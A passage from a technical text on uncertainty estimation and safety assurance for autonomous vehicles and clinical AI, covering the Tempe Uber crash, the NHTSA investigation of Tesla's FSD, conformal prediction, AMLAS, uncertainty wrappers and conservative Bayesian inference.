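| Tracking over time | A range for position and speed, and the probability that the object is still there | It starts again when the label changes, or deletes an object that a parked van hides for a second |
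| Prediction | Several possible paths, each with a probability and a region around it | It passes on only the likeliest path |
| Motion planning | The risk of each possible manoeuvre | It puts the same fixed margin around everything |
| Fallback | A measure of how well the car can see at the moment | It reacts only after missing an object |

### From detection to a predicted path

Suppose a detector sees a figure with a bicycle at the kerb and gives it a 45% probability of being a cyclist, 35% of being a pedestrian and 20% of being something else. Suppose also that 5% of cyclists in that position cross the road within three seconds, along with 60% of pedestrians and 30% of unknown objects. The probability that this one crosses is

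0.45 × 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.29

If the detector passes on only the label "cyclist", the prediction software gets 5% instead of 29%, and no later step can recover the difference.

Public datasets contribute to this loss. Shah and colleagues point out that most driving datasets contain no label probabilities, so a prediction network trained on them can't learn to use such probabilities.

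Tracking adds information about movement. If each position measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, two measurements a second apart give a speed estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.4 m/s. That is enough to distinguish someone walking at 1.4 m/s from a post, even if the software cannot identify the object.

Tracking can also produce overconfident estimates. Suppose the software assigns 60% to "cyclist" and 40% to "pedestrian" in each of five frames. If it treats the frames as independent, it multiplies the odds and gets 88% for "cyclist". But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the correct figure may be little more than 60%.

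How other road users will move depends partly on what the self-driving car does. According to Ullrich and colleagues, a car drives more aggressively if its predictions assume that others will respond to its plan, and more passively if they don't. A 90% probability that the driver in the next lane will make room may therefore be right only if the car signals and starts to merge. Recorded drives can't fully test such a probability, because they show only what happened after the manoeuvre the car made.

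Good perception isn't enough either. Ullrich and colleagues compare a motorway with an urban street just after school has finished. Sensor readings of the open space ahead are much the same in both places, and a detector could report equal confidence that the space is empty, but on the street a child may run out from between parked cars.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what the software did. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

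| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser sensor) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and travelling along the next lane |
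| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane. Steering around it is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

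The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history it had no measured speed for her, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

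Uber's engineers deliberately delayed emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. If these limits made a collision unavoidable, the software did not brake as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

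### What keeping the uncertainty could have changed

Keeping her earlier positions would probably have helped more than keeping the label probabilities. The software had no model of a person crossing there, so it might have predicted the wrong path under any of the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". But a series of positions would have shown something moving sideways towards the car's lane.

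The car had time to use that information. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was 243 feet (74 metres) away and travelling at 44.8 mph. Braking at 3 m/s², less than half the software's limit, would have stopped it in about 73 metres. Even a smaller reduction in speed would have given her longer to get out of the way. With the hardest braking the software's limits allowed, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The label changed repeatedly while the car could still have stopped.

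The NTSB's figures imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Braking without the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to only 30–35 mph, because the software required braking to build up slowly. If the full 7 m/s² of braking had been available immediately, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph.

A tested uncertainty estimate might also have made the wait unnecessary for some alarms. If Uber had known how often alarms at each confidence level were real, it could have let the car brake immediately for the most reliable ones and checked only the rest.

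Other failures had nothing to do with uncertainty. The NTSB named the probable cause as the inattention of the operator, who had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that this system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but it suggests that a simple, independent braking system might have saved her without any uncertainty estimate. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving, kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a collision.

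### Planning around a region instead of a point

A planner that receives a probability distribution can limit the risk of each path with a chance constraint, such as a collision probability of no more than 5%. In Shah and colleagues' planner, the prediction for another vehicle is a set of bell curves, each with a centre μ and a spread Σ. For each curve, the vehicle's true position y lies inside the ellipse

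(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) ≤ β, where β = −2 ln(1 − p)

with probability p. The planner enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and keeps the car out of the result. If the standard deviation σ is the same in every direction, the ellipse is a circle with a radius of 2.45σ at 95% and 3.03σ at 99%.

Shah and colleagues describe their region as the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability, which is true only if the car must avoid every point in the ellipse. A car directly behind another, at the edge of the 95% region, hits it only if the other car is more than 2.45σ closer than predicted, which has a probability of about 0.7%. A gap of 1.64σ would keep the risk at 5%. Engineers should calculate the collision risk itself before deciding that a planner is too cautious or not cautious enough.

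Conformal prediction replaces the bell curve with errors measured on recorded trajectories. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), a paper on a robot that balances on a ball, calculates a separate radius for each future moment. Each radius has its own guarantee, so with 95% coverage at each of ten moments in a plan, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50%. To guarantee 95% for the whole plan, the robot can use 99.5% at each moment, which requires at least 199 recorded trajectories instead of 19. If the errors followed a bell curve, the radius would grow from 2.45σ to 3.26σ.

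In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) avoid this division by giving each recorded run a single score. The score is the run's largest prediction error across all moments and road users, with each error measured as a multiple of a typical error for that situation. A cut-off on this score then covers the whole run.

The car's own movement is uncertain too, for example on a wet road. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures the difference between planned and actual trajectories and tightens the planner's safety limits to allow for it.

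Conformal regions lose their guarantee when people behave differently from those in the recordings. Rahaman and colleagues suggest measuring a condition the car can observe, such as traffic density, and using a generative model to produce synthetic trajectories for that condition. They then enlarge the region to allow for differences between synthetic and real behaviour. In a simulator, their method led to fewer safety violations than an earlier one that used a single fixed set of recordings. But the developer has to decide in advance how large a difference to allow for, and the method may not help if behaviour changes for a reason the car doesn't measure.

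*CoCoNav* (2026), a paper on robots in crowds, instead uses a version of the adaptive conformal prediction described earlier. Rahaman and colleagues object that the method's long-run guarantee doesn't ensure the robot is safe at any particular moment, an objection that is decisive for a car.

The most cautious approach is to avoid every position that another road user could physically reach. Suppose a pedestrian needs t seconds to reach the car's path, and the car takes r seconds to react and can brake at a m/s². To be sure of passing or stopping in time, the car can drive no faster than

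v = 2a × (t − r)

If the pedestrian could run at 2 m/s and stood 2 metres from the car's path, a car that reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s² would have to stay below about 35 km/h. At 1 metre, the limit would be about 10 km/h, so a car that followed this rule would have to pass every crowded bus stop very slowly.

### What caution costs

Wider regions also reduce how many cars a road can carry. This table assumes a lane of 4.5-metre cars travelling at 50 km/h, two seconds apart, with an extra gap to allow for uncertainty about where the car in front will be:

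| Standard deviation of the predicted position | Extra gap at 95% | Extra gap at 99.5% | Cars per hour at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 1,550 |
| 1 m | 2.4 m | 3.3 m | 1,410 |
| 2 m | 4.9 m | 6.5 m | 1,290 |
| 4 m | 9.8 m | 13.0 m | 1,100 |

Improving the car's predictions shortens the gap more than lowering the coverage does. Halving the standard deviation from 4 metres to 2, with coverage kept at 99.5%, shortens the gap by 6.5 metres. Lowering the coverage to 95% instead shortens it by only 3.2 metres and increases the risk.

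Needless braking can cause accidents as well as delays. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed unexpected braking, and human drivers also get rear-ended. Still, Uber had some reason to fear false alarms.

One way to limit needless caution is to estimate how much resolving an uncertainty would improve the car's plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* does this by sampling possible versions of the scene and calculating the penalty for the best plan in each. Suppose an object has a 70% probability of being a plastic bag and a 30% probability of being a child. Slowing down has a penalty of 5 either way, while keeping speed has a penalty of 0 if the object is a bag and 1,000 if it is a child. Without more information, the car should slow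 down, for a penalty of 5. If it could identify the object first, it would slow down only for the child, for an average penalty of 1.5. Identifying the object would therefore reduce the average penalty by 3.5, which may justify another look with a slower and more accurate model.

### Does it improve driving?

Shah and colleagues tested their planner in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. They combined it with two versions of nearly the same prediction network. One, HAICU, had learned from label probabilities as well as movement. The other, Trajectron++, had not. They also tried a simple rule that every road user keeps its current speed and direction. With predictions eight seconds ahead, the results were:

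| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress compared with an expert driver | 68% | 43% | 77% |
| Average time to collision | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Average position error, best of five predictions | 5.7 m | 4.7 m | 3.9 m |

HAICU drove best, although its predicted positions were the least accurate. Shah and colleagues attribute this to better calibration, but HAICU and Trajectron++ both had an expected calibration error of 0.13. The larger difference was that HAICU predicted smaller regions, which left the planner more room to drive. The reported entropies imply that these regions typically had about one-sixth of the area of Trajectron++'s.

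The experiment is also weaker evidence for passing uncertainty along than it seems. The simulated scenes contained no label probabilities, so HAICU ran without the information it had been trained to use. Its lead over the constant-speed rule, 0.79 to 0.72, is small enough to be due to chance.

Shah and colleagues then rescaled HAICU's variances to narrow or widen the regions. Dividing the variances by three raised its driving score from 0.73 to 0.77, while multiplying them by five lowered it to 0.64. They conclude that HAICU was too cautious, though their planner's oversized keep-out region may be part of the reason. Narrowing the regions also reduced the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, so a developer who chose the width by driving score alone could give up safety for progress.

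### Models that go straight from camera to path

An end-to-end model learns perception, prediction and planning together, and some versions output only a path or steering commands. Such a model may never assign a probability to a label, such as a 70% chance that an object is a pedestrian, which leaves no label probability to calibrate. Ullrich and colleagues warn that an end-to-end system also lacks the checks that engineers can carry out on separate modules.

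Developers can still measure the uncertainty of the path, for example by comparing the paths that several models produce. But a wide spread doesn't always reflect uncertainty about what is ahead. If half the paths go left around a parked lorry and half go right, all the models may have detected the lorry, but the average path goes straight into it. As with other ensembles, the spread may also be close to zero if every model has failed to detect the same pedestrian.

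Another option is to train the model to report objects as well as a path. Engineers can then calibrate the probabilities it reports for those objects, but they still have to show that the probabilities affect the driving. For example, they could add fog over a pedestrian in a recorded scene and check whether the car slows down as the reported probability falls.

*SUPER-AD* (2025) criticises earlier end-to-end planners for ignoring uncertainty in perception, and for describing uncertainty with ellipses too rigid for real streets. Its model uses uncertainty to help choose a path, instead of only to exclude doubtful areas, and outperformed systems that combine several kinds of sensor. This result supports using uncertainty inside the model, but it doesn't show that the estimates are calibrated or identify the model's dangerous errors.

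### When the cameras can't see

In fog, a camera may detect no objects, just as on an empty road. The car therefore needs a separate estimate of how far it can see, and the right response depends on whether the car or the driver will brake. With 50 metres of visibility, a car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in time from about 88 km/h. If a driver who needs two seconds to react must brake instead, the safe speed falls to about 57 km/h. If the car alerts the driver only when a vehicle appears out of the fog, the delay uses up the distance needed to stop.

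NHTSA, the US federal road-safety agency, is investigating whether Tesla's driver assistance system gives such warnings too late. The system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, relies on cameras, and the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It includes software that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras. NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crashes.

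On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

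Tesla began working on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency also believes there may have been more crashes than Tesla reported, because limitations in the company's data made crashes hard to identify consistently.

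In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert and the time between the first loss of visibility and the warning. It also asks for the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases, and asks whether changes to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards. An engineer would need these figures to judge the threshold.

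NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer several of the questions, including those on alert thresholds and false braking. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation, so it is still unclear whether the system has a safety defect.

### Showing uncertainty to a driver

The investigation also covers how the car warns its driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made these changes and what tests it had done on drivers' ability to respond. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but a driver who is looking elsewhere can miss it.

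Advertising can also affect how drivers interpret an alert. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain a post claiming that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes that claim has less reason to take over when the screen shows a yellow warning in snow.

Experiments in driving simulators suggest that a continuous display of the car's uncertainty can help. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin et al., 2013) reports a test of 59 Swedish drivers in simulated snow. Drivers who could see how well the car was handling the conditions took control faster when necessary than the others. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away may be reasonable if the display is reliable, but it is dangerous when the display shows high confidence and the car is making a mistake.

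In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a simpler design, a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. Both experiments took place in simulators, where people know that a crash can't hurt them and may expect something to go wrong. Neither result supports replacing early warnings with an alert at the last moment. The operator in Tempe got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any display to help.

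### Slowing down, stopping or asking for help

A driverless car has no one on board to take over. It can slow down to gain time, pull over, stop in its lane or request advice from remote staff. Slowing down is usually the best first response because it is easy to reverse. Stopping in a lane in thick fog may protect the people ahead but expose the passengers to a collision from behind. Pulling over requires information about what is beside the car. Remote staff can explain an unusual scene, but they can't react quickly enough to prevent a collision that is a second away.

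Remote help can also fail when many cars become uncertain at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

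Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each request for help takes one person 30 seconds to answer. If each car asks for help once every five hours, two people can handle the average workload. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the company needs 50 people. It can't tell from average demand on ordinary days whether it has enough staff, so it should test its fallback on days when the whole fleet is uncertain for the same reason. It could also let cars cross without confirmation where tests show they do so safely, and send its staff only the remaining requests.

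## Building the assurance argument

An assurance argument connects the limit on errors, the uncertainty estimate, the test results and the fallback to a decision about whether to use the product. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three basic parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For example, a test result of "95% coverage" is evidence, but somebody still has to explain why that coverage makes a patient or a pedestrian safe enough.

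### Claims, evidence and doubts

For the mole software, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for the software to clear some patients and defer the doubtful ones to a dermatologist. The claim needs a context, such as "version 2.1, for adults at three named hospitals, with the cameras it supports". Without one, a new camera could make the claim false and nobody would know that the argument no longer applied. Below the top claim come sub-claims, each with its own evidence and doubts (the figures are invented):

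| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable if up to 1.3% of cleared patients have melanoma | A record of how clinicians and patients agreed on the costs | Did they understand that 1.3% means 13 people in every 1,000 cleared? |
| The software meets this limit | One melanoma among 400 cleared patients within a year, a 95% upper limit of 1.2% | Did every patient come back for follow-up? |
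| A dermatologist sees deferred patients in time | Three months of waiting times | What happens in the holidays? |
| The software will keep meeting the limit | A plan to re-examine random cleared patients every month | Will the hospital have the staff to do it? |

Missing follow-up data could invalidate the whole argument. If two of the patients who never came back also had melanoma, the upper limit would be 1.9%, and the software would fail.

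The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 attaches "assurance claim points" to its example argument. Each marks a place where the developer justifies one link separately, which keeps the main argument short enough to read. The draft gives examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. For the mole software, the assumption might be that next year's patients will resemble the 400 in the test, and the evidence might be the follow-up records. The inference is that the four sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim. They may not be enough, because the software could clear someone who has a different skin cancer, and none of the sub-claims covers that.

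### AMLAS and the data behind the estimate

Researchers at the University of York published the AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes its aim as linking the hazards of the whole system to safety requirements on the machine-learning part. The method has six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the assurance argument, and developers return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

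The stop-sign example by Hawkins, who led the work on AMLAS, shows how the data can introduce doubts. The car is meant for UK roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and show 43 types of sign. The developers remove images of signs that UK roads don't have. The data still lacks British signs that German roads don't have, so the argument needs separate evidence for those.

Hawkins also wants the training data to contain equal numbers of each sign. This helps the detector learn rare signs, but it can make the detector overestimate how common they are. Developers therefore have to calibrate its probabilities on images with realistic proportions of each sign. For the test data, Hawkins advises against equal numbers but adds extra images of difficult conditions, such as fog combined with low light. These images help testers find failures, but to estimate the error rate on the road,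 testers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs there.

### The AI Clinician

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Doctors don't agree on the right doses, so the team defined four decisions that are usually dangerous:

- giving a patient with low blood pressure no vasopressors and little or no fluid
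- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid in the body
- giving the maximum dose of fluids to a patient who already has too much.

They then retrained the system with a penalty for these decisions and counted how often each decision-maker chose one of them, using 984,269 decision points from intensive-care records:

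| | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The evidence supports only the claim that the retrained system recommends these four decisions less often than clinicians made them. It doesn't show that the system is safe. The counts come from the training data, and the team tested the system on the same four decisions it had penalised. The clinicians may also have had good reasons for their decisions that the records don't show. Lee and colleagues point out that many arguments for AI rely on comparing it with a human or automated baseline that nobody certified. The retrained system did better than the baseline but still recommended a hazardous decision about once in every 52 decisions. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

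The four rules depend on the patient's condition and the dose, not on how certain the system is. If the developers added an uncertainty estimate, they would need a further sub-claim that the system defers when it has seen too few similar patients. The third hazard could arise at only 661 decision points. Even if the system made no hazardous recommendations at those points, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such recommendations would be about 0.45%, and higher if many of the points came from the same patients.

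### From crashes to missed frames

An assurance argument for a self-driving car has to connect crashes with errors in single frames. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, criticise an earlier template for leaving this step out. Its sample claims included that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that the detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, but the template didn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) similarly emphasises turning safety targets for the system into numerical requirements on its components.

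Salay and colleagues calculate the crash rate for each dangerous pattern of errors:

crash rate = frequency of the situation × chance of a dangerous series of errors × chance that the errors cause a crash

They add up these rates, plus an allowance for patterns nobody thought of. Errors are more common in some conditions, so they calculate the middle term separately for each condition, from the error rate per frame.

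Their example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames. In the worst case, a further half-second without braking, or five frames, makes a crash unavoidable. The detector therefore has to miss the vehicle in at least 14 of up to 55 frames:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
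| Frames in which the detector missed the vehicle ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of 14 or more misses, at the upper limit | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |

Weighting the two kinds of scene gives a dangerous series of errors on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one such approach every 500 metres, or 80 an hour at 40 km/h. Their limit would therefore allow a crash about every 125 hours, far too often for a car on public roads. The true rate may be much lower, but this evidence isn't enough to show that it is.

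Crowded scenes account for 89% of the limit because the test contained so few of them, even though the detector missed fewer vehicles in those scenes. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the overall limit would be almost nine times lower. A developer can use an argument with numbers to decide which data to collect next.

The 11% is also too optimistic. Salay and colleagues used an approximation that is unreliable with only three misses in 67 frames. An exact calculation gives about 15%, which raises the limit to roughly one crash every eight hours.

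The assumption that misses are independent is even weaker. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may miss an unusual vehicle in every frame. If that happened with one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the rate of dangerous errors would be ten times their limit. As with stop signs, the remedy is to test whole approaches to stopped vehicles and count those with unflagged misses.

This structure makes updates easier because retraining the detector changes only the error rates per frame. The developer can test the retrained detector on the same kinds of scene and recalculate the crash rate without rewriting the rest of the argument.

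### Uncertainty wrappers

Uncertainty wrappers, which appeared earlier in DIN's traffic-sign example, give an assurance argument something that most uncertainty estimates don't, an upper limit on the chance of error under the current conditions. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the method. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

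1. List conditions that affect errors and that the system can measure, such as rain and distance.
2. Run the model on labelled cases and use a decision tree to divide them into groups with similar error rates.
3. Run the model on new, representative cases and count the errors in each group.
4. Calculate an upper limit on each group's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. In use, measure the conditions, find the group and report its upper limit.

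For a pedestrian detector, the result might look like this:

| Conditions | Cases | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, up to 15 m | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Dry, over 15 m | 1,500 | 12 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Rain, up to 15 m | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Rain, over 15 m | 400 | 20 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

In the first row, the observed rate is 0.2%, but a detector with a true error rate slightly above 0.5% would make three errors or fewer about 5% of the time. The argument may therefore use 0.5%, not 0.2%. An engineer can read the table and question it, which is much harder with the weights of a neural network. The car also doesn't have to drive on a dry day as if it were raining. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* likewise notes that estimates for specific situations can allow higher performance because the system doesn't always have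 to assume the worst case.

As with tests of many subgroups, the more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one limit is wrong by chance, so developers should choose a higher confidence level. Each limit also applies to its group on average. A child in a dark coat on a dry evening gets the same 0.5% limit as an adult in a bright jacket unless the wrapper measures something that distinguishes them.

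Another drawback is that the limit changes suddenly at a boundary. In the table, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres has a limit of 0.5% and one at 15.1 metres has 1.3%, although the images may be almost identical. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these steps, using simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were the most promising, but all five methods were harder to interpret and took more computation than a single tree.

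Wrappers also need care when a system combines several frames. Suppose three frames of a traffic sign have error limits of 10%, 5% and 8%. Multiplying them gives 0.04%, which is right only if the errors are independent. Taking the lowest gives 5%, but this relies on whichever limit is lowest, even if it is too low by mistake. Taking the highest gives 10% and gains nothing from the extra frames. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) instead calibrates a wrapper on the combined answer, using conditions such as the number of frames so far and the share that agree. This improved the estimates for German traffic signs. However, the calibration data came from only 392 original series of images, each in 28 artificially altered versions, so counting every image as an independent case would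 give a limit that was far too low.

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which has a similar weakness, applies wrappers to models that identify types of white blood cell. The method turns the uncertainty about each cell into a range for the whole sample. If the model labels 300 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes with an error limit of 1%, and the other 700 as not lymphocytes with a limit of 0.5%, the sample contains between 297 and 303.5 lymphocytes, or about 30%. The range is useful to a doctor, who cares about the proportion rather than any single cell.

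The calibration data contained about 2.3 million cells from only 33 people, and all 100 donors in the study were healthy. The team left out the wrapper's check for inputs outside the intended domain because every sample came from inside it. A hospital that wanted to diagnose immune disorders would need that check and would have to calibrate the wrapper on patients with those disorders.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares uncertainty wrappers with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable error estimates for single answers. For prediction sets, combining the two methods adapted best to different cases.

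### When the input may be outside the domain

The 0.5% applies only to conditions like those in the test. Let u be the upper limit on errors inside the intended domain and q the chance that an input comes from outside it. Nobody can test everything outside the domain, so the cautious assumption is that the system is always wrong there:

total error ≤ 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − q)

With u = 0.5% and q = 0.1%, the total is about 0.6%. If q is 1%, the total is about 1.5%, and two-thirds of that comes from the car being outside its intended domain rather than from the model. Keeping the car within that domain would then reduce the total more than improving the detector would.

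Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, work through a longer example. Software must miss a stop sign without a warning in fewer than 0.2% of images that contain one, with 99.99% confidence. As the argument takes in more facts, the error rate that the test has to demonstrate changes:

| Added to the argument | Highest acceptable upper limit on missed signs |
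|---|---|
| Nothing but the test | 0.20% |
| A 0.05% chance that the car is outside the domain | 0.15% |
| A monitor that detects at least 30% of the misses | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects 99% of drives outside Germany, which make up half of the cases outside the domain | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test images | 0.15% |

The monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42%, but the developer may use only the lower limit of 30% in the argument. A tested uncertainty estimate lets the developer justify a model that would otherwise fail.

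Even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly reduce the acceptable number of misses, because in the worst case every wrong label hides a missed sign. With the test alone, if 0.1% of labels were wrong, the model would have to miss fewer than 64 signs in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149. A company may therefore gain more by checking its labels than by retraining its model.

Kläs and colleagues count the GPS check because engineers can estimate how often it detects that a car has left Germany. They don't count a general out-of-distribution detector, because engineers can measure its false alarms but have no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs with which to establish how much it misses. They still recommend using one as a last line of defence.

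The confidence levels also need to be combined. If two limits each have 99.99% confidence, both are right with at least 99.98% confidence, but at 95% each, the combined confidence may be only 90%. The estimated 0.05% chance of leaving the domain is based partly on expert judgment, so no sample size can guarantee it.

### Doubts about the argument itself

When a system reports a 0.5% chance of error, it expresses uncertainty in its output. A reviewer who doubts that the 0.5% is right is uncertain about the argument. Nolte, Salem and colleagues explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) how Burton and Herd (2023) connect the two. The world is unpredictable, sensors capture only part of it, and the system draws imperfect conclusions from their data. Together these create "assurance uncertainty", or doubt about whether a safety claim is true. More sensor data may resolve a doubtful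 detection, but it can't correct a safety argument that omits driving in snow.

Doubt about the argument can matter more than the error rate it supports. Suppose an engineer is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses. In the worst case, it always fails if the engineer is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

1 − (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1%

Almost all of this comes from the 1% of doubt. The worst case is extreme, but a regulator still learns little from a claim of "one in a million" unless it comes with a stated level of confidence.

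Conservative Bayesian inference combines such doubts with test results. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out its basis in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a starting probability for every possible error rate, which nobody can justify in detail. The conservative version needs only one or two judgments and uses the worst case for everything else.

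Suppose an assessor gives a probability θ that the rate of unflagged errors is no higher than an ambitious goal g, based on how carefully the developers worked. The argument needs the rate to be no higher than a looser limit L. After n independent cases without an unflagged error, the probability that the system meets L is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ]

For a goal of 0.01% and a limit of 0.1%, reaching 95% takes very different amounts of testing:

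| Assessor's confidence in the goal before the test | Cases needed without an unflagged error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The test-size formula given earlier requires 2,995 cases, regardless of prior beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference, by contrast, requires fewer cases when there is evidence of good engineering, but an assessor who is too trusting could cut the test by almost three-quarters. Somebody other than the developer should choose θ and record the reasons. After a single unflagged error, this version of the method supports no claim unless the assessor has also set a lower limit on the plausible error rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

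### Can anyone put a number on confidence?

Some researchers calculate a confidence score for a whole argument from scores for its parts. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017) and found that they could all give implausible results. The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible answer, not with experiments or historical data.

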